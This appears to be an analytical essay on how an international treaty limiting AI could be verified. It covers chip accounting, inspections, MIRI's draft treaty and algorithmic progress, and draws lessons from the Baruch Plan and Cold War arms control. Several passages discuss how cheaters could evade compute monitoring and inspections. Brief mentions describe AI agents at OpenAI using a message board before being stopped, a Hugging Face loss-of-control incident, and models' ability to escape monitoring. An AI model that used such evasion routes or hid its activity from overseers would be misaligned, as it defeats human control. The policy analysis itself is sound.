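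Cheating on an AI agreement seems hard to detect because civilian and military uses are difficult to tell apart and can share the same infrastructure. A model that finds software flaws can protect a bank or attack one, and the same data centre may serve hospitals, shops and an army.

An agreement can avoid part of the first problem by limiting all large training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then need to know only how big a run was, and perhaps whether a data centre was training a new model or running an existing one. This makes the limit easier to check, but countries would also lose some civilian benefits. Inspectors would still have to enter data centres that hold other people's data.

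The best target might be something more like a nuclear plant, such as the few factories that make advanced AI chips.

### Counting chips

Chip accounting starts at those factories. Inspectors record each chip as it is made, follow its sale, and compare the total with the chips that companies declare. This limits how much computing power a secret project could have, but it doesn't show what any chip is doing.

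New chips are easier to track than those already in use. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, think governments must also find the existing chips, even though newer ones will soon outnumber them. The danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and even a small share of all chips can provide a lot of computing power.

Suppose the world has 10 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, and inspectors find 98.5% of them, as Scott Alexander expects. That leaves 150,000 missing. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could do 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days.

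This is a worst case, because the missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners. A government that gathered 150,000 chips in one place would need 210 megawatts of electricity, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, and intelligence agencies might well notice. A project with 7,900 chips would need only 11 megawatts but could still do 10²⁶ operations in a year.

Intelligence agencies therefore have to look for undeclared data centres. IFP wants American agencies to combine satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip trade. It also expects them to do much of the checking if governments need a deal before better tools are ready. They have the great advantage of not needing the other country's permission, just as countries didn't need permission to monitor each other's warships between the world wars. But finding a data centre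 doesn't reveal what it is being used for.

### Checking what the chips do

IFP describes four ways to check declared data centres without revealing everything inside them:

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Meters that record signals such as power use | What type of work is probably running | The purpose or content of the work |
| Secure mechanisms built into chips | Whether certain claims about a chip's use are true | Anything about chips that lack them |
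| Re-running a small sample of jobs | Whether the owner described those jobs honestly | Jobs the owner never declared |
| A trusted AI that reads secret data, answers a question and erases its memory | Whether it found a violation | That the AI itself is reliable |

Sampling can be effective because a cheat has to avoid detection many times. If inspectors re-run 1% of jobs at random, they have a 26% chance of catching at least one of 30 falsely described jobs, and a 95% chance if there are 300. A violation that took only a few jobs would probably go undetected, so inspectors would need to check the largest jobs more often.

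None of the four methods is ready. By IFP's count, barely 50 people in the world work on this kind of verification, and most of the promising ideas don't have working prototypes yet. Testing equipment is also expensive. A rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.

IFP proposes a competition to find the weaknesses before a treaty depends on the tools. Each team would receive a small cluster, sign mock agreements about how to use it, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. This would test the tools much better than a demonstration by their inventors. If the tools passed, a treaty would be more plausible, but they could still fail against China's or America's intelligence services, which are stronger opponents than a team with a prize budget.

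### Inspectors inside the companies

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, thinks governments could start without any of these tools. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read messages, code, experiment records and computing logs, but couldn't change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. AI agents could search them and pass anything suspicious to a person.

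With that much access, inspectors could enforce rules that satellites could not check. They could examine the largest computing jobs for forbidden research, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and stop agents from launching training runs. They could also restrict the later stages of training to approved subjects, such as medicine or safety.

Choussat and Khoja claim that this requires only political will, not new inventions. That is largely true for companies both governments know about. A big training run involves many people, machines and records, and an inspector reading those records daily should notice it within days or weeks. Such inspections would sharply reduce *D*. Because they would not reveal a secret laboratory elsewhere, Choussat and Khoja would add chip accounting, satellite images and electricity records.

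Access to records doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them. At OpenAI, a team noticed the agents' message board almost two months before the company stopped the agents. Foreign inspectors would know the systems less well than OpenAI's own staff. They would also struggle to tell safety research from attempts to make models more capable, since some work is both.

The bigger difficulty is that inspections could expose secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies already leak them. Researchers change employers and discuss breakthroughs on company messaging systems, and foreign governments can bribe staff or hack networks. If rivals can steal the secrets anyway, inspections reveal little new, and the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between transparency and security would be mild.

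This reply is stronger for research ideas than for the other things an inspector might see. A map of a company's computer systems could help a state sabotage them, and American companies now do work for the armed forces. Anthropic's redactions also suggest that it doesn't regard its secrets as already lost. Even if secrets are easy to steal, theft is easier to slow down than an inspection that gives inspectors a right to the same material.

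Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, which would be a domestic trial of this idea. The evaluators will come from several organisations, and will report incidents and monitor how much research AI does, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A successful trial would show that outsiders can follow a frontier lab's work without stopping it, but would provide less evidence about whether Anthropic could accept Chinese inspectors.

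### People who might talk

Employees can reveal what instruments miss, including a project's purpose or an undeclared laboratory. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research their treaty would forbid, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. IFP wants Congress to protect people who report dangers from automated AI research in the United States.

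If each person on a secret project has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 people has a 63% chance of being exposed that year, while a project with 50 people has a 10% chance. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so whistleblowers may become less useful while cheating becomes more dangerous.

A lack of tips from insiders is also very weak evidence that a country is complying, though a government could reasonably act on a good tip. An engineer in an authoritarian country might need a safe way to leave before speaking, and one who believed in the project might never want to speak.

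### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines nearly all these methods. Its limits depend on the total number of operations used in training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |

The treaty's upper limit is low enough that it would have forbidden DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

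Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, they would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and almost five years to perform 10²⁴. The chip limit would therefore slow a secret violation even if inspectors never found the machines.

Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until engineers could build tamper-resistant controls into the hardware. They would also check that developers used only approved methods in medium-sized training runs. An unfamiliar method would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.

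The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty, and each could do its own checks. Scher and colleagues think a pause by these two alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, so they want nearly every country to join. Open violations would bring sanctions, followed by attempts to disrupt the project if sanctions failed.

Their choice to leave the chips in place shortens *B*, because a country that abandoned the treaty could quickly start training on machines it already had. If the signatories dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But dismantling the chips would also destroy the machines that run today's AI.

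Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They admit it would leak some sensitive information, give up the American lead and impose large costs on industry. They also warn that it might stop working if AI came to need much less computing power.

### When better algorithms need fewer chips

This warning points to the strongest technical objection to limits on computing power, which is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts different tests on one scale, estimates a factor of about six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) analyzes models from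 2023 to 2025 and estimates a factor between 16 and 60. Its estimate is higher partly because it includes improvements made after a model's initial training.

The difference matters enormously for a treaty. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need about 7,900 H100 chips running for a year. If the trend continues, a secret project could later match it with far fewer:

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
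|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2,600 | 880 |
| 6 times | 1,300 | 220 |
| 16 times | 500 | 31 |
| 60 times | 130 | 2 |

The 16-chip limit would keep this model out of reach for more than five years at the slowest rate, but for only about 18 months at the fastest. These projections are probably too pessimistic for a treaty that also restricts research, as MIRI's would.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

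The next day, the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Plan A would make training methods public on the assumption that inspectors could see every group of chips large enough to use them. If leading models need less computing power than Plan A assumed, smaller groups of chips become dangerous sooner. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more, and that the danger depends on what those models need. Both points are sound. The disclosure doesn't prove that a small secret project could reach the frontier now, but it weakens any plan that assumed this was many years away.

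A treaty could limit AI ability instead of computing power, but ability is harder to measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Under his proposal, companies would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their AI.

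Kaplan thinks the measure is weakest in the later stages of training, when reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A limit on loss alone might therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could bring other safety risks. He would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can escape monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. Outsiders would need access inside the company to verify these.

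### Research needs chips too

The best reply to the algorithm objection is that a secret project must do more than one training run. Researchers find better methods by trying many ideas, and most trials need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

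METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's speedup in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, because Anthropic would also have given its researchers more computing power. If so, limiting computing power would slow research more than METR's estimate implies.

The formula agrees with Kokotajlo's guess that a 60% cut in research computing would slow progress by 25 to 50%. It gives 34% if the labour stays the same. It also gives a rough idea of how a secret project would fare:

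| Share of a leading lab's computing power | Speed with equally good human researchers | Speed if AIs do the research on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 10% |
| 1% | 13% | 1% |

A secret project with 1% of a leading lab's chips and a full human staff would take about eight years to make one year of ordinary progress, which is a long breakout time. Replacing the staff with AI would make the project easier to hide but slower, because running the AI researchers would take chips away from their experiments.

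The reply works less well against a project that only copies. Copying a published method avoids most of the trials needed to find it, so the speeds in the table apply to a secret project trying to move beyond the frontier, not one catching up to it. Copying would be less of a threat to an agreement that froze AI at a safe level than to one that set its ceiling close to the dangerous level.

Small projects may also gain less from copied methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers in which one improvement makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. This effect would slow a secret project by an uncertain amount, but a project large enough to be dangerous might also be large enough to benefit from the copied methods.

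If experiments matter so much, governments could limit all the computing power a company uses for research, as Kokotajlo suggests, and not only its largest training run. To make this checkable, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. In their example, pacing reduces the share of a company's computing power used for research that makes AI more capable from about two thirds to 20%.

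Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%. By Tadepalli's formula, its research would go about 13% faster than the rules allowed, a gain of roughly six weeks a year. Rival governments could probably tolerate that for a few years. Over a decade the gain would exceed a year, not counting any gain from chips missing from the company's logs.

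## What limits great powers have accepted before

Great powers have often agreed to limit their weapons, even with rivals they distrusted, and have given up weapons they could have built. But they have almost never let an outside body overrule them on a question of security. The claim that great powers never cede security decisions is therefore close to true only if it means that they never let anyone else make those decisions.

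Great powers came closest to letting an outside body make decisions for them in 1946, when the United States proposed to give up its atomic bombs and put the technology under an international authority. The Baruch Plan, as the proposal was known, failed within a year.

### A monopoly on offer

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and for the next four years no other country had one. In January 1946 the new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 countries, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race in a new technology and influential Americans considered giving up their country's monopoly. The Second World War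 had just ended, many people expected the next war to be atomic, and scientists who had worked on the bomb were campaigning for international control.

The American plan began with a group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Their March 1946 study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. The early steps in making nuclear fuel are the same whether the fuel is for a power station or a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. The consultants wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and do all the dangerous work. Only the authority would be allowed to run such a plant, so any national plant would be an obvious violation, whatever its stated purpose.

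The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the arrangement collapsed, each side would have some of them on its own territory, and no state would be left defenceless because it had joined.

Part of the plan rested on the consultants' belief that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, so that countries could use it in power stations but not in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this isn't possible. An AI treaty could go wrong in the same way if it relied on a safeguard that later turned out not to work.

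President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch promised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that he would not share secrets or accept a treaty unless there were safeguards, and its chairman agreed to skip his confirmation hearing, according to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, so he left more of the mining and refining to private industry and added punishment for violations. The original report had relied on openness and cooperation to enforce the rules, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan.

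### An authority without a veto

Baruch presented his version on June 14, 1946. The speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would:

- own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security
- license and inspect all other atomic work
- do all research on atomic explosives, so that it would always know enough to recognise cheating
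- promote peaceful uses of atomic energy

Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the authority everything it knew about producing atomic energy.

Baruch proposed punishing countries for possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing one of the authority's plants, interfering with its work, or running a dangerous project without a licence. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to protect itself or a friend, so Baruch wanted an exception to the veto for atomic energy. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said.

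His reason was breakout time, since a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized one of the authority's plants on its own soil might need 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants around the world made the plan fairer but shortened breakout time. MIRI's draft AI treaty has the same weakness, because it leaves chips in the countries that own them. Baruch wanted a fast response to make up for the short warning, and a veto could have delayed that response indefinitely.

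For a great power, this meant accepting that other countries could vote to punish it, possibly by war. The five permanent members had protected themselves from that danger only a year earlier, when they signed a UN Charter that gave each of them a veto.

### The Soviet counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
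|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up controls in stages, beginning with a survey of raw materials | Ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| Existing American bombs | Disposed of once the controls were working | Destroyed within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Under the international authority | No international ownership |
| Checking | Ownership, licences and inspections | A committee to study methods |
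| Punishment | International, with no veto | National laws, with any Security Council action subject to the veto |

Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up both cards before the United States gave up anything comparable. If Washington disliked what it learned, it could have stopped there and kept its bombs, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

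In July Gromyko told the commission that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. He said only cooperation, not inspection, could guarantee peace.

The commission then asked its scientists whether control was possible. They reported in October that they had found no basis in the available facts for thinking that effective control was technologically infeasible. The Soviet member called this conclusion hypothetical because most of the information came from the United States and was incomplete. The negotiations ultimately failed for political reasons.

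The Soviet Union also conceded more than people usually remember. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's papers. On October 12 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, one of the delegation's scientific advisers, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to reject checking altogether. On November 9 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By the end of the year Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. This meant the Soviet Union had agreed, at least in words, that foreigners could outvote it on inspections, though it still refused to be outvoted on punishment.

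Baruch then pressed for a vote. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had privately complained about American inflexibility, and only Australia and Brazil supported an immediate showdown. The commission approved its report on December 30, ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), reporting for the New York Herald Tribune, called this a triumph for the American plan. But the plan, which would have abolished the veto, still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

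The Baruch Plan had no real chance of adoption by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* recounts that the UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952 and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed.

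### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several factors were each probably enough to cause it. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and he did not seem to fear an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

American support was also shallow. The United States was shrinking its army, and its generals thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe. Many officials expected the monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. But two of the government's leading science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and one month after the first American test.

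By mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up any hope it had for the Baruch Plan, and the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. They were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan.

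The veto may have mattered less than Baruch thought. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. That is a good argument against making the veto an ultimatum, but it doesn't show that the Soviet objection was baseless. America and its allies dominated the UN, and Skobel'tsyn expected any international authority to be "in reality, probably… American". In a speech recorded in a 1949 parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky argued that an authority that owned all nuclear fuel could paralyse the economic development of many countries.

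The plan's failure therefore has at least two explanations, with different lessons for AI. If Moscow refused because no great power will obey an international body, governments should give up on such bodies and negotiate reciprocal limits. If it refused because the terms would have kept America ahead, they should look for fairer terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues favours the second explanation. They argue that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. An American proposal to freeze AI at today's level would have that problem even if it involved no global body.

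Realists can reasonably reply that the terms could hardly have been fair. One country had the bomb and the other didn't, so any order of steps would have left one of them exposed for a while. The United States has no such monopoly in AI. A lead of several months should be easier to bargain over than sole possession of a weapon, although a decisive breakthrough could recreate the problem.

Zaidi and Dafoe report that after the Baruch Plan failed, the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Some Americans wanted to use the US nuclear monopoly while it lasted. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum threatening to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the plan. Truman did not do this, partly because the American public did not want another war. This case is relevant to Fearon's theory that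 a country facing a large shift in power may attack to prevent it, because the United States saw such a shift coming and held back. But many officials thought the shift was further off than it was.

### Limits without a global body

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better precedent for the agreements that AI powers might sign. Five naval powers were competing to build warships, and they stopped by agreeing on fixed ratios between the tonnages of their fleets. No authority governed them, and the treaty didn't create one. Each country kept its own navy, made its own decisions and judged for itself whether the others were complying. They could do this without inspectors because the limits covered large warships, which spies could count.

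The naval treaty worked until Japan left it. Fixed ratios rank the countries in an agreement, so it lasts only as long as the lower-ranked ones accept their place. A cap on AI chips that limited China to a permanent fraction of America's total would have the same weakness. The treaty also shows the value of limiting something visible. Data centres are easier to see than algorithms, as battleships were, but a count of them is a worse measure of a country's AI than a count of battleships was of its navy.

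Later agreements differed mainly in how countries checked them:

| Agreement | What it limited | How countries checked | Could it overrule a great power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | All dangerous atomic work | International ownership and inspection | Yes |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Large warships | Their own intelligence | No |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | The spread of nuclear weapons | International inspectors | No |
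| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | One class of missiles | On-site inspection by the two parties | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | No verification system | No |

The NPT comes closest to a global system, since IAEA inspectors check that civilian nuclear work stays civilian. But it restricts countries without the bomb far more than the great powers, and critics have long complained that it divides the world into haves and have-nots. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its rules.

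In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) argues that the United States and China should copy this approach, using their joint dominance of AI to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Both countries would have a strong shared interest in doing so. In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed a gentler version called "NPT+", which would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI, set rules for its use and share the benefits with everyone else. Neither proposal would do much to slow the race between the two leaders, just as the NPT did not end the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

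The INF Treaty did restrain the leading powers. Washington and Moscow gave up a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors onto their sites, a serious intrusion for a great power to accept. Each still decided for itself what the inspectors' findings meant and what to do about them. Hatz describes a 2024 study in which Hickey uses the treaty to argue that engineers should make permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to tell apart before diplomats write rules about them.

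New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. An agreement with an end date is easier to sign than a permanent transfer of authority because each side can reconsider, but it also leaves the rivals free to race again once it expires. That would be a serious drawback for AI if chip stocks had grown in the meantime, as they do in Plan A.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. This is the strongest precedent against an AI agreement based on declarations alone, because AI research resembles biology more than it resembles missiles. AI and biological research both have huge civilian uses, and much of the work can be hidden in a small building.

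Supporters of coordination also cite the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It shows that nearly every country can agree to give up a useful technology. But no country feared that rivals would use these chemicals to threaten its security, so the protocol is weak evidence of what states will do when their security is at stake.

Rivals can sometimes cooperate on safety without accepting limits. Hatz summarises a study by Ding (2024) of American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing was harder when the technology was more complex, because engineers had to work closely together and each side risked exposing sensitive information. Simple AI safety methods might therefore spread quite easily between rivals, while methods that depend on details of a company's best models might not.

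### A scare, or equality, or both

Two conditions often appear in explanations of why great powers accept limits. One is a scare, and the other is rough parity between the rivals, so that neither has to accept being second.

The Cold War seems to offer evidence for both sides. The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in 1962, but Ferguson says they reached no agreement to limit their arsenals until the 1970s, because the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up. *Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that led to those agreements as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. It acknowledges that the SALT agreements did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals, but says they prepared the way for treaties that went further.

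A scare alone isn't enough to produce an agreement. Hiroshima was a far bigger shock than anything AI has caused, and it led only to a proposal, the Baruch Plan. It did change what governments were willing to discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a spectacular new technology, together with a sense that normal politics has failed, can turn proposals that once looked naive into official policy. The same history suggests that support for such proposals fades fast, since in 1946 it had largely gone before the negotiations were half over.

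Parity isn't strictly necessary, since the naval powers accepted unequal fleet ratios in 1922. Parity probably matters more when there are only two rivals and the weapon could decide a war. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military strength among the few changes that might have rescued international control of atomic weapons in 1946, because the United States and the Soviet Union could then have made matching concessions.

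Ferguson thinks China needs an agreement now because it is behind and vulnerable to an American attack, whereas the Soviets waited to accept limits until they had caught up. He may be right, but his own historical example is evidence against this. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it responded by building a bomb as fast as it could. China might behave differently if it were offered better terms than Stalin was, or if it doubted that it could ever catch up.

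Parity may also be harder to reach in AI. A country that can still destroy its enemy after suffering a surprise attack gains little from more warheads, so two rivals that both have this ability can stop building them without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which a country would likewise have enough AI capability. If another few months of progress always bring a useful advantage, two equal rivals still have a reason to race.

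But the United States and China already have the mutual vulnerability that Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT required, because each has nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that AI can't take those weapons away, either country can tolerate being slightly behind in AI. Boudreaux and colleagues think the two countries lack a shared idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. American and Soviet strategists had decades to develop one for missiles.

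### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, so American officials who offered to hand over their atomic plants were offering government property. A government that made the same offer about AI would have to force Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to hand over theirs. The US government is poorly equipped to do this. Ferguson notes that CAISI, its AI testing centre, has a budget of $10 million, which is less than a senior researcher at a top lab can earn.

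AI also advances faster than governments have negotiated arms control. Roughly a decade passed between the Cuban missile crisis and the first limits on strategic arsenals. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that other developers, including those who release their models openly, would match Mythos within six to 18 months. If a treaty to stop the spread of such models took as long to negotiate as the Cold War agreements, almost anyone could have such a model by the time the treaty was signed. Governments would then have to limit future models, or the chips needed to build them.

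AI is also easier to conceal. Other countries can detect a nuclear test or see missiles being deployed, but chips aren't radioactive, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a model's parameters. The difference is easy to exaggerate, though, because nuclear programmes were not transparent at first. The Soviet test of 1949 surprised most American intelligence officials. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker, who thinks governments could make AI about as easy to verify as nuclear arms if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance.

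The largest difference between AI and atomic energy may be their civilian value. In 1946 nobody knew what atomic energy was worth, and it existed in only a few places, so an international authority could have taken over the dangerous parts without disrupting much. Even eighty years later, nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's electricity. AI is already used throughout the economy. Vyshinsky's complaint that an authority could paralyse a country's development would be much more persuasive about AI, unless the authority's powers stopped well short of ordinary commercial use.

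People could also see the damage an atomic bomb did. The Hugging Face incident was a warning about losing control of AI, but it did far less damage. Governments might not get a clear demonstration of the danger until it is too late to act on it.

Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons make agreement on AI easier. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other, whereas today's great powers trade, study each other's research and have more interests in common. A bomb stays under its owner's control unless somebody steals it. If a superintelligent system might escape its owner's control without being stolen, each country has a reason to limit its own programme that no nuclear power had.

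### The danger of choosing convenient cases

Almost anyone can find a precedent that supports their view of AI. Sceptics cite the Baruch Plan and the Soviet biological weapons programme, while supporters of coordination cite the INF Treaty and the ozone agreement. Hatz's review is also biased, because it covers only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and so leaves out people who concluded there were none.

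Lists of famous treaties also leave out arms races that produced no agreement, which Coe and Vaynman consider the normal case. Vaynman and Volpe's survey of 24 military technologies is a fairer sample because it includes failures. Its result suggests poor prospects for an agreement limiting AI, because AI is widespread and its military uses are hard to separate from its civilian ones.

The failure of the Baruch Plan is weaker evidence against a global body than it seems. No other proposal of this kind has got as far, and even if such proposals succeeded 80% of the time, one in five would still fail, so a single failure can't show that they are hopeless. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend paying less attention to the outcome and more to why people acted as they did. Those reasons give the sceptics more support, because Stalin's determination to have his own bomb and America's reluctance to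 give up its lead both look as if they could easily recur. The great powers also insisted on a veto in the UN Charter when nobody outside a few governments knew about the bomb, which suggests that their dislike of being overruled had little to do with atomic energy.

The evidence for reciprocal limits is broader, but it comes from agreements about things that countries could count. No great power has accepted a limit on a technology that was hidden, commercially vital and improving every few months. That lack of precedent doesn't rule out an agreement, since no country had accepted foreign inspectors at its missile sites before the INF Treaty.

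## Are the United States and China willing to accept limits?

Any government can say it wants safe AI, whether or not it would accept limits, so rivals learn little from such statements. They learn more from actions that a government would avoid if it did not intend to cooperate. Statements are the weakest evidence, followed by talks, then disclosure of what a country's developers are doing, and finally limits that bind those developers.

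Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a government would accept a verified cap on AI if its rival did too. With invented figures for how willing and unwilling governments behave, Bayes' rule shows how far each act should change that estimate:

| What the government does | Chance if willing | Chance if unwilling | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises human control of AI | 90% | 80% | 22% |
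| Agrees to talks | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Tells its rival about its own AI accidents | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| Accepts a verified limit on its own developers | 50% | 2% | 86% |

Praise and talks are weak evidence that a government is willing to accept limits, because an unwilling government could also use them to please voters and allies, and they might persuade a rival to slow down. Saying nothing to a rival about accidents is also evidence, though weaker than disclosing them. With the same figures, it lowers the estimated chance that a government is willing from 20% to about 11%.

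### Words from Washington

American officials have been clearest in rejecting a global body to govern AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later he supported a new dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The US government has also asked the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, not to govern AI. These statements are credible because American conduct has matched them.

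They are much weaker evidence about reciprocal limits. Kratsios was objecting to what he called "a globalist scheme of control". A cap that Washington negotiated with Beijing and verified through its own intelligence agencies would not obviously be such a scheme.

President Trump has been cooler towards limits. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. He conceded that "we could put guardrails", but complained that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that wouldn't happen.

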